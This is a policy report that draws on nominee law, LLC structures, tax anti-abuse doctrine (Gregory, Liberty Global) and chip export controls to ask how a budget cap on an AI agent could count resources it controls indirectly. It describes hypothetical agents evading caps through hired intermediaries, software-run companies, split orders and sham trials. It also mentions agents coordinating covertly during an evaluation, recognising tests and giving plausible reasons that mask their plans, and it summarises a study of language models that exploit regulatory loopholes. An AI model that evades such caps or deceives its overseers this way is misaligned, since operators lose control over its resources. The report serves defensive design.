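A nominee uses someone else's money, follows someone else's instructions and bears no risk of loss. These three features also help to decide whether something a hired person owns should count against an AI agent's budget. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a woman named Ana $2,000.

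- If the money is a wage for photographing shops and she spends it on a laptop, the laptop is hers. The agent can't tell her what to do with it.
- If the agent tells her to buy a laptop with the money, keep it switched on and run whatever programs it sends, the laptop should count as the agent's holding.
- If she already owns the laptop and the agent pays her to run its programs for a month, the computing power should count for that month, but the laptop remains hers.

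In each case the agent's account shows only a payment of $2,000. The cases differ in the instructions that came with the payment and in what Ana must do afterwards. A payment gate that required a copy of every hiring contract would collect most of the facts needed to tell them apart.

Outside securities law, American courts usually decide such cases under agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Agency*, which judges often follow, describes an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The agent's authorized acts count as those of the other person, the principal. Cash-reporting law similarly requires banks to add up deposits made "on behalf of" one customer.

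The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as unable to be a principal or an agent, so a court would probably attribute Ana's purchase to the company that operates the AI system. That would settle who is liable, but if the company runs several AI agents, a budget also has to record which of them instructed Ana.

A test based on power also has to leave out people who handle property in the ordinary course of business. The Code of Federal Regulations does this with specific exceptions:

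- Stockbrokers are not beneficial owners of customers' shares merely because the shares are registered in their name and stock exchange rules let them vote on routine matters.
- Banks that take shares as security for a loan are not beneficial owners until the borrower has defaulted and the bank decides to use its power to vote or sell.
- Underwriters, who buy new shares from a company to resell them, have 40 days before the shares count as theirs.

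The underwriter qualifies for its exception only if it acts in good faith, and the bank loses its exception if it made the loan to influence control of the company.

The SEC applied similar reasoning to banks that sell swaps. A bank that buys shares to hedge a swap does not form a group with its client, even if both knew it would buy them, provided it acts on its own initiative and the parties signed the swap for purely commercial reasons. This does not hold if the bank buys on the client's instructions. Under a similar rule, an AI agent's budget would include processors that a supplier buys because the agent asked for them and promised to take them all, but not stock that the supplier orders because it expects the agent to be a good customer.

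### Companies run by software

An AI agent could also hold property through a company it runs. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows software to control a company that no human owns. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC, becomes its only member, and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws. The company now has no members, but it remains a legal person that can hold property and sign contracts.

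Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has no members, and a widely used model statute does so after 90 days. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement could change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, which would give each a member without any human owner.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that this misreads the statutes, and that courts would probably not let a company survive with nobody behind it. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted that such companies were possible but thought them dangerous, because criminals could use them and states competing for company registrations would have little reason to forbid them. The disagreement is mainly about how courts would read statutes written with human members in mind.

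A human member could make the dispute irrelevant. Someone who owns all of an LLC can agree, for a fee, to do nothing except follow a program's decisions. The company then has an owner on paper, and the program has nearly the same practical power as in Bayern's version, at least until the owner breaks the agreement.

Both structures defeat the ownership tests. The memberless LLC has no stakes to add or multiply, and in the pair of LLCs the chain of ownership runs in a circle and never reaches a person. If the company has a human member, the tests attribute everything to someone who makes no decisions. Rule 13d-3 tests for power, which fits these cases better, but it applies to a "person", and software isn't one. A budget that counts whatever the system can direct would include the company's whole bank balance in all three cases. To apply it, a checker needs the operating agreement or evidence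 of who approves the company's payments.

### Agreements that leave no record

Payments, option contracts, account permissions and written instructions all leave records that a program can read. A tacit agreement usually has to be inferred, and the CSX judges drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Kaplan found that TCI and 3G had formed a group by 13 February 2007. He relied on their existing relationship, 3G's purchases soon after meetings with TCI, and their parallel preparations for a contest over the board. Winter answered that TCI and 3G talked so often because a 3G affiliate was an investor in TCI, that the preparations dated from autumn 2007, and that nothing showed the two had coordinated their purchases in February.

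The funds had opened conversations by declaring that they were not forming a group, but Kaplan refused to let "incantations and formalities" decide the matter.

AI agents can coordinate too. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that supposedly separate agents had done so during an evaluation. Their messages may be easier to obtain than those of hedge fund managers if the agents use a channel that the operator records. Matching purchases are weaker evidence of coordination, because two copies of one model that receive the same price data may order the same processors on the same morning without any contact.

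A designer could replace the inference with a checkable rule that adds together the holdings of any agents that exchange messages about purchases. This rule would treat two agents that only compared prices as a group, which the SEC took care to avoid for shareholders. It would also miss agents that agreed on a plan in advance or communicated through an unrecorded channel.

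## Substance over form and general anti-abuse rules

Even a cap that counts bank accounts, options, swaps and the computers of hired people can miss an arrangement its designer didn't foresee. Tax law has a fallback for such cases. Under the principle of substance over form, a court judges an arrangement by its real effect and purpose rather than its legal label. Many countries have also enacted a general anti-abuse rule, a broad provision that cancels the benefit of arrangements that follow the text of the law but defeat its purpose. Rule 13d-3(b), which Judge Kaplan used against TCI, is similar but protects only one reporting duty.

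### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money herself. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* describes the obvious route, in which United Mortgage would sell the shares and pay her the proceeds as a dividend. She would then have owed tax on the whole amount. Instead she used the rules on company reorganisations, which let owners rearrange a business without paying tax along the way.

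| Date in 1928 | Step | Why it met the statute |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | United Mortgage formed a new company, Averill Corporation | The law did not ask why anyone formed a company |
| 21 September | United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory | A transfer of assets counted as a reorganisation if the old company or its shareholders controlled the new one straight afterwards. Shareholders paid no tax on shares they received under a plan of reorganisation |
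| 24 September | Averill dissolved and gave Gregory the Monitor shares | The law treated a payout from a dissolving company as the price of the owner's shares, so only the gain was taxable, at the lower rate for capital gains |
| 24 September | Gregory sold the Monitor shares for $133,333.33 | They had not risen in value since she received them, so there was no further gain |

Gregory subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner, Guy Helvering, disregarded Averill and taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend of $133,333.33. The Board of Tax Appeals first sided with Gregory because each step fitted the statute's definitions. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

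The justices accepted much of Gregory's argument. They agreed that taxpayers have a legal right to reduce their taxes by lawful means and that Averill was a validly formed company. They also said that her wish to avoid tax did not decide the case. The question was "whether what was done … was the thing which the statute intended". The statute covered transfers made under a plan of reorganisation, which the justices understood as a plan to reorganise a business. Averill never did any business, and nobody meant it to. It existed for six days to transfer shares from one owner to another.

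A similar question could arise if an AI budget capped an agent at 100 processors but exempted machines on a free trial of less than 30 days. The agent could order 1,000 processors, return them on day 29 and order 1,000 more. This would satisfy the wording of the exemption, even though the agent was not trying the machines out.

### Treating several steps as one

Gregory's scheme depended on applying the law to each step separately. Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts can also combine formally separate steps and tax the result. They use three tests to decide when steps belong together. Suppose the purchasing agent has a limit of $10,000 per purchase and buys the parts of a $30,000 server in four orders of $7,500, a month apart and from different suppliers.

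- **Binding commitment.** A court joins the steps if the parties were legally bound to take the later ones when they took the first. The agent had signed nothing about the later orders, so they remain four purchases.
- **Mutual interdependence.** A court joins the steps if the early ones would have been pointless without the rest. A case and a power supply are little use without processors, so the orders probably count as one purchase.
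- **End result.** A court joins the steps if the parties intended from the start to reach the final outcome by way of them. The answer depends on what the agent planned when it placed the first order.

A program could apply the binding-commitment test to a set of contracts, but an agent can avoid it by not signing anything in advance. The end-result test is much harder to avoid but requires evidence of intent.

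In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the tax outcome depended on evidence of intent. The owners of several McDonald's restaurants exchanged their companies for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within a year. The exchange was tax-free only if they had meant to keep the shares. The Tax Court believed that the owners had meant to keep them and changed their minds after the exchange, so it treated the exchange and the sale as separate. If they had planned the sale all along, the exchange would have been taxable, even with the same transactions on the same dates.

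### The American economic-substance test

After *Gregory*, American courts developed a more general doctrine that denies tax benefits to transactions without economic substance. They disagreed about what a taxpayer had to show. Some courts accepted either a real economic effect or a business purpose, while others demanded both. In 2010 Congress settled that question in section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

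- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that tax effect.

A taxpayer may rely on expected profit to meet these conditions only if the present value of the pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the present value of the tax saved. For example, a trade expected to earn $20,000 and save $2 million in tax is unlikely to qualify, because the profit is only 1 percent of the saving. The statute sets no minimum percentage.

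A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and owes the unpaid tax with interest, plus a penalty of 20 percent of that tax, or 40 percent if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Taxpayers can escape many other tax penalties by showing that they acted in good faith and with reasonable cause, for instance on a lawyer's advice, but Congress removed that defence for this penalty.

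### Project Soy

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, based its decision in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) on the word "relevant". Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, had found a gap in the 2017 tax law. That law taxes American owners each year on most earnings of foreign companies they control. It also lets an American company deduct dividends it receives from foreign companies. According to the trial court, Congress meant this deduction only for earnings exempt from the yearly tax.

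The gap came from an attribution rule. If Liberty Global sold its Belgian subsidiary to its British parent, the law would treat Liberty Global as owning the parent's shares, so the Belgian company would still count as American-controlled. But only Americans who actually owned shares on the last day of the company's tax year owed the yearly tax. Earnings that arose just before the sale would therefore escape that tax and could also support a deduction.

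Liberty Global's advisers drafted sixteen versions of a plan they called Project Soy. In the first three steps, over a few days in December 2018, the group changed the legal form and financing of its Belgian companies, which created $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. In the last step, a subsidiary sold the Belgian business to the British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Because of the new earnings, Liberty Global could treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it.

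The Treasury tried to close the gap with a regulation. Liberty Global had expected this, and its first tax return complied with the regulation. Two months later it filed an amended return, and then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without asking for public comment. The government also opposed the refund under the step-transaction and economic substance doctrines. The court decided the case on economic substance without ruling on the step-transaction argument.

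Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps met neither condition of section 7701(o). It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the plan complied with the Code and consisted of ordinary choices about how to organise and finance a company. In April 2026 two of the three judges rejected this argument. They held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the Code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. They also judged all four steps as one transaction, reasoning that planners could otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

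Judge Allison Eid, dissenting, read the older cases as using the doctrine to interpret terms that concern economic facts, such as "reorganization" in *Gregory* or "loss" and "indebtedness" in later cases. She examined each step of Project Soy separately and found nothing false in any of them. The Belgian business had really gained value, and taxpayers may choose when to sell. In 1991 the Supreme Court had allowed a savings bank to deduct losses from a swap of mortgages made purely for tax reasons, because the losses were real.

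In August the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. The law remains unsettled nationally. The Tax Court had held in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), as Eid did, that relevance is a separate question from the two conditions.

### The British and European rules

The UK enacted its general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. It applies to abusive arrangements that have obtaining a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Under this test, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test, the taxpayer wins if a sensible person could think the arrangement reasonable, even if the judge does not.

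The Act lists signs of abuse, including contrived or abnormal steps, an attempt to exploit a shortcoming in the law, and a result that conflicts with the policy behind the provisions. HMRC, the UK tax authority, must prove that the arrangement is abusive. Before using the rule, it must generally refer the case to an independent advisory panel, and three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was reasonable. Courts must take the opinion into account but need not follow it. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel did not consider it reasonable for a company to reward its directors in gold bullion, which they quickly sold for cash. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose under the rule can also face a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage.

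Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required member states to have a general anti-abuse rule for corporate tax since 2019. A tax authority must ignore an arrangement if obtaining a tax advantage was one of its main purposes, the advantage defeats the object or purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement is not genuine. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality, so the authority can ignore one artificial step and respect the rest. The authority then calculates the tax under national law without whatever it has ignored. The directive has no equivalent of double reasonableness, although a member state may add its own safeguards.

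### Weisbach's argument for standards

Rules take more work to write than standards because the drafter has to work out the answers in advance, while a standard leaves that work to whoever applies it in each case. The law professor Louis Kaplow concluded in 1992 that lawmakers should write rules for common events and leave rare ones to standards. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax is unusual because rare events become common.

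Suppose a tax rule gives the wrong result for one transaction in 10,000. In most fields a drafter could ignore such a rare error because people wouldn't seek it out. A speed limit of 70 may be too high in fog, for example, but drivers don't go looking for fog. In tax, if the transaction saves $1 million, advisers will find it and sell it to every company that can use it. The legislature then has to write an exception, which has odd cases of its own, and the rules keep growing.

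Weisbach proposes keeping the rules simple and adding a standard that overrides them when someone exploits a gap. The drafter can then omit rare transactions, because nobody gains by seeking them out. The standard doesn't affect most people, so they can rely on the simple rules. A congressional committee gave a similar reason for section 7701(o) in 2010, writing that no system made only of rules could prescribe the right outcome for every transaction planners might devise.

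It is less clear that standards have simplified tax law in practice. American courts have had *Gregory* since 1935, and the Code is still enormous. The UK has continued to add narrow anti-avoidance rules since 2013. Weisbach could reply that both countries would have needed even more rules without a standard, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Certainty and fair notice

The main objection to a standard is that taxpayers cannot tell what they owe before they act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported a rehearing for Liberty Global, called the relevance requirement an "important guardrail". It repeated Eid's complaint that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. The Code often encourages people to act for tax reasons, for example through clean energy credits, and Eid argued that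 applying the doctrine to every transaction would undermine these incentives. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) also criticised the ruling for giving little useful guidance.

Weisbach replied in later work that tax planning produces nothing of value to society, so a rule that discourages some of it does little harm. This is persuasive for a plan like Project Soy, which had no purpose except the deduction, but less so for a company that wants to reorganise for business reasons and has to pay lawyers to find out whether it may choose the cheaper form.

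A related objection, made by the American Forest & Paper Association in the same case, is that it is unfair to punish people under a test they could not have foreseen. In Conventus Law's summary, people who rely in good faith on the words of the Code can't be expected to predict that a court will recharacterise what they did, yet they face penalties without a defence. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) also warned that the ruling affects how companies should assess penalty risk and what they disclose.

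Liberty Global had plenty of warning. Its executives knew that the Treasury could close the gap retroactively, and its advisers had called the plan's target a "mismatch". A lawyer's blog post, *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026), called the steps "farcical". But the objection is stronger for taxpayers whose cases are less clear. Losing an unexpected benefit leaves them roughly where they would have been without the scheme, whereas a 20 percent penalty with no good-faith defence leaves them worse off if they guess wrong. The British test handles this better because a taxpayer loses only if no sensible person could have defended the arrangement.

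### Patching rules against a trained model

Weisbach's account predicts that closing one loophole will send planners to the next, much like the nearest unblocked strategy in AI safety. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with a language model in place of the planners. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems:

- 32 use real regulations, with the amendments that later closed known loopholes taken out.
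- 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes.
- 20 move those invented regulations into fictional worlds.

In each round, the model reads the rules, a list of what earns and loses points, and any patches so far. It then writes a group of plans for getting a high score, without being asked to look for loopholes. The simulator, a second language model (Gemini 3 Flash), translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a fixed description, and awards points. Plans that break a patch earn nothing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planning model towards plans that scored well. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch against that loophole for the next round's rules.

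Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that use the same number of attempts but don't train the model. One samples all the plans at once, without showing the model any patches. Another prompts the model again each round with the growing list of patches. The third, EvoPrompt, combines and mutates earlier prompts to make new ones. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found. For the real regulations, it also shows precision, the share of a method's plans that matched a known loophole.

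| Method | Real regulations: found | Real regulations: precision | Invented: found | Fictional: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The trained model found 61.25 percent of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. For airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments by combining tricks such as booking a cheaper flight that connects in the city the traveller wants and leaving the airport there. But the untrained model found 53.75 percent in one round of sampling, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. A model may also have read about these loopholes, since they are public knowledge. That problem is smaller for the invented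 and fictional rules, where the trained model did not come first.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the real regulations, which gave more direct evidence about patching. On the rules for drug patents, the model found 64 distinct loopholes, and the system wrote 58 patches. Early patches resembled a 2003 reform that limited how often a patent holder could delay a cheaper rival, and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on payments to rivals for staying off the market. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Many plans kept the same underlying trick and changed only enough to comply with the wording of the latest patch.

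The patches had some effect. In most of the five cases, the best scores came early. By the last round, none of the model's plans got past the accumulated patches in four cases, and 17 percent did in the fifth, airline tickets. The pass rate doesn't show whether an honest plan would still have been possible under so many restrictions, though a legislator could read it as success after dozens of amendments.

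When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. The trained model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found when asked to judge its own plans. Designs that rely on a model to judge abuse could therefore miss many cases, though a separate model with different instructions might do better.

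The study's main weakness is that its simulator is a language model, so a plan can score well because the simulator misreads it. People who checked a sample judged 89.8 percent of the simulator's readings of plans reasonable. The same model also decided whether a plan matched a real amendment, and agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The simulated regulators only add text, while real regulators investigate, sue and change their minds. The results support Weisbach's claim that patches lead to further loopholes. But Liu and colleagues never gave the simulated regulators a general anti-abuse rule, so the results don't show that a standard would have stopped the model.

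### Searching for tax plans

*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype that searches for loopholes more transparently. It encodes a small set of tax and company laws in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A search program then generates ways to organise a multinational company that owns a patent, with each step setting up a subsidiary, licensing the patent or transferring it. Sales are fixed at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland.

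Every complete plan had the same sales, so profits after tax should have been about the same. But when the researchers ranked the plans by profit, profits fell in sharp steps, each a sign that one group of plans had a legal advantage the next lacked. Plans in the most profitable group used a particular Dutch provision almost three times on average, compared with about 0.2 times in the next group.

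A second program learned rules that describe the most profitable plans. The rules described an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to companies in the other countries. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. About five in six of the plans that matched the rules were in the high-profit group.

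The program had an easier task than a tax adviser, because people had already chosen which laws to translate, including those that the real scheme used, and the program had only three kinds of action to combine. Fratrič and colleagues say the main bottleneck is translating legal text into code, because the language models they tried were not reliable enough at it.

The search program applied something like a substance test by comparing plans that were economically the same and looking for the reason some were taxed less. It could do so because its designers had defined every possible plan and decided which ones counted as the same. Outside such a model, somebody has to make those decisions for each case.

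### Why purpose is hard to compute

A rule might forbid an AI agent from entering an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid its budget. A program could not apply this rule from payment records alone, because they do not show the agent's purpose. Schemers could have left the same records as the restaurant owners in *Penrod*. Courts infer purpose from emails, planning documents and admissions. An AI agent may leave more of this evidence than a person, since its operator can store its reasoning and messages. But training that rewards acceptable reasons may teach the agent to write them whatever its plan.

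Other tests depend on what would have happened otherwise, rather than on motive. Section 7701(o) requires a comparison of the taxpayer's position with and without the transaction, and a tax advantage exists only relative to an alternative. Suppose the agent with a cap of 100 processors rents 1,000 by the hour. If it would otherwise have bought 1,000, the rental avoided the cap. If it would otherwise have sent the job to an ordinary cloud service that the cap allows, the rental may not have avoided the cap. Armstrong and Turner had the same difficulty choosing an alternative when they tried to define inaction as a baseline for their penalties.

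An AI agent's operator can get evidence that isn't available for a taxpayer, by running the agent again without the cap and comparing the two plans. If the agent buys the server itself when there is no cap but hires Ana to buy it when there is one, the cap probably caused the change. The agent's plans may vary from run to run, so the operator would need many runs, and a capable agent might recognise the test. Even a clear result would show only that the cap influenced the agent, not that it avoided the cap. An agent that complies by buying 90 processors instead of 1,000 has also changed its plan because of the cap.

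To tell the two apart, someone has to decide what the cap was meant to prevent. A designer can make this easier by writing the purpose down, for example that the agent must not direct more than 100 processors at a time by any means. Judges had to infer Congress's purpose from a statute and its history, and in Liberty Global's case they disagreed. Even with a written purpose, a reviewer must apply it to arrangements the designer did not foresee and choose whether to judge a series of steps together or one at a time; Eid and the majority differed on that choice.

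A program can detect signs that often accompany abuse, such as a company that lasts six days, money that returns to its source, or steps that make no sense on their own. If these signs automatically block payments, they become fixed rules that an agent can evade, for example by keeping its company open for a month. They are more useful for sending cases to a human reviewer, who can apply a standard.

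A tax authority can act years later, cancelling the benefit and collecting the money with interest. But if an agent has already used 1,000 processors to do something dangerous, cancelling the arrangement does not undo it. A reviewer would therefore have to judge unusual arrangements before the agent acts, which would slow legitimate work. Penalties after the event could still fall on the operator, who has money to lose and can change the agent's instructions.

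## Who is charged with computing power under export controls and AI statutes

Computing power is the resource people most often propose to limit for AI systems, and governments already regulate it. US export controls restrict who can get the chips that train and run large AI models, while California and the European Union place duties on companies that train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. Each of these laws needs a rule for whose computing power to count. Companies have used gaps in the export controls, and the US government has tried to close two of them since September 2025.

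### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered only the organisation it named, not its legally distinct subsidiaries, though BIS told exporters to treat a listed owner as a warning sign. A listed company could therefore order goods through a new subsidiary until BIS noticed and listed the subsidiary too.

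The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties directly or indirectly own at least 50 percent. Like the OFAC rule, it adds together the stakes of several listed owners. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

Under the rule, an exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner must also find out how large the stake is. If it can't, it must get a licence or settle the doubt some other way before shipping. A listed owner's large minority stake doesn't trigger the restrictions, but BIS described it as a red flag that calls for further checks.

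Attribution by ownership applies to working businesses as well as shell companies. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had listed in December 2024. Once the Affiliates Rule took effect, exporters had to treat Nexperia as listed too, although it had factories and customers in Europe and was not created to get around the list.

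The rule operated for only six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, so as of December 2026 an Entity List entry again covers only the organisation it names.

The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods. A separate rule already requires a licence to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whether or not BIS has listed it. That rule didn't stop Chinese companies from using chips that somebody else had bought.

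### Why renting escaped the limit

Export controls developed around objects that cross borders. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore give customers remote access, sending them only the results of the computation, even if they were in a country to which shipping the chips required a licence.

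Companies used the gap soon after the first controls on AI chips in 2022. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. This is the relabelling described at the start of the report.

It was unclear whether BIS could close the gap without new legislation. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The Senate had not passed it by early December. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines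 cloud services too narrowly.

BIS acted before the Senate did. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January. Under its main provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain customers. This requirement does not cover the service itself, so the rule does not wholly overturn the 2009 opinion. Some news reports describe the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

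The new rule applies at export and also requires a licence if the use of the chips changes after delivery. Otherwise, a data centre could easily avoid it by buying chips for local customers and switching to Chinese customers a month later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

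### Headquarters, ultimate parents and 12 million units

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. For a subsidiary, the test is where the ultimate parent is based, not the ownership stakes multiplied along the chain, so a wholly owned Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm counts as Chinese.

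This test is less precise when no single company is at the top. If a Shanghai firm and a Malaysian firm each own half of a joint venture based in Kuala Lumpur, it isn't obvious which is the ultimate parent. BIS expects data centres and exporters to look beyond the address and investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries.

A company can also be exempt because of where its parent is based. The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be passed on. Companies based in the United States, and foreign companies with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly.

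"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

aggregate TPP = the sum, over all the chips, of speed × bit length.

Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the later B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Because the limit is set in TPP, a customer can't stay under it by switching to fewer, faster chips.

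The threshold applies to the rate of computation and does not limit how long a customer may sustain it. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At full speed, a customer just under the threshold could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months. That is the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of full speed the same number of operations would take more than a year.

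Morrison Foerster explains that the total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads as a single unit. The table applies this to a customer that wants 800 H100s, or about 12.6 million TPP.

| Arrangement | Total under the rule | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company rents all 800 in one data centre | 12.6 million | Yes |
| The company's Singapore subsidiary rents them | 12.6 million | Yes |
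| The company rents 400 in each of two linked data centres | 12.6 million | Yes |
| The company rents 400 in each of two data centres with no link | 6.3 million at each | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each in one data centre | 12.6 million if the rule adds customers together | Disputable |

The fourth row has the same gap as cash reporting by separate banks, and closing it would require a shared record of who rents what computing power.

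The last row depends on how one reads the threshold. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others. Adding together the computing power of all restricted customers suits a rule about data centres, and it would stop a Chinese group from renting through several companies whose connection nobody can prove. But a small customer could then push a data centre over the threshold because of what unrelated customers rent there. Morrison Foerster list the threshold and the method of adding as points on which companies should consider commenting, and suggest that operators with several sites think about serving restricted customers separately.

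The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025, would instead have added up the chips sent to each final recipient in a calendar year. Exporters could have sent each one up to 26.9 million TPP with little formality, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could have multiplied this allowance by setting up more recipients, or waited until January for a new one. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it.

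### Criticisms of the remote-access rule

Critics of enforcement say that many restricted chips get past the existing export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Compared with that, needing a licence for a data centre with 800 chips may look like a minor obstacle.

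The estimate concerns chips that physically reached China, however, and rented chips are easier to monitor because they stay in a known building and the operator records each customer's use for billing. The customer's identity is harder to establish. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which under export law includes deliberately ignoring an obvious likelihood, but an honest operator may see no sign of a well-hidden front company. BIS responds by requiring more investigation of customers and threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

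Critics also object to the rule's cost. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some suppliers had begun to cut back before then. In early November, Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reported that Nvidia wanted its data-centre customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and that foreign cloud providers expected to lose business. Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) reported that, after BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argued more broadly that the bills preceding the rule would probably slow AI development in the United States itself.

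The $12.58 billion overstates the unintended harm, because ending some of that business was the purpose of the rule. A better measure would be the business lost with customers who posed no risk. BIS tried to limit that loss by considering licence applications case by case and by exempting the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. The exemption requires someone to check what the chips are being used for, which is harder to establish from a bill than the number of chips.

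Nvidia's reported 51 percent test measures the share of a company's revenue that comes from Chinese customers, rather than the computing power it supplies to them. A large data-centre company could therefore earn 45 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers and pass, while supplying them with many times 12 million TPP. A small company with 100 chips could fail because of a single Chinese client.

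### California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue

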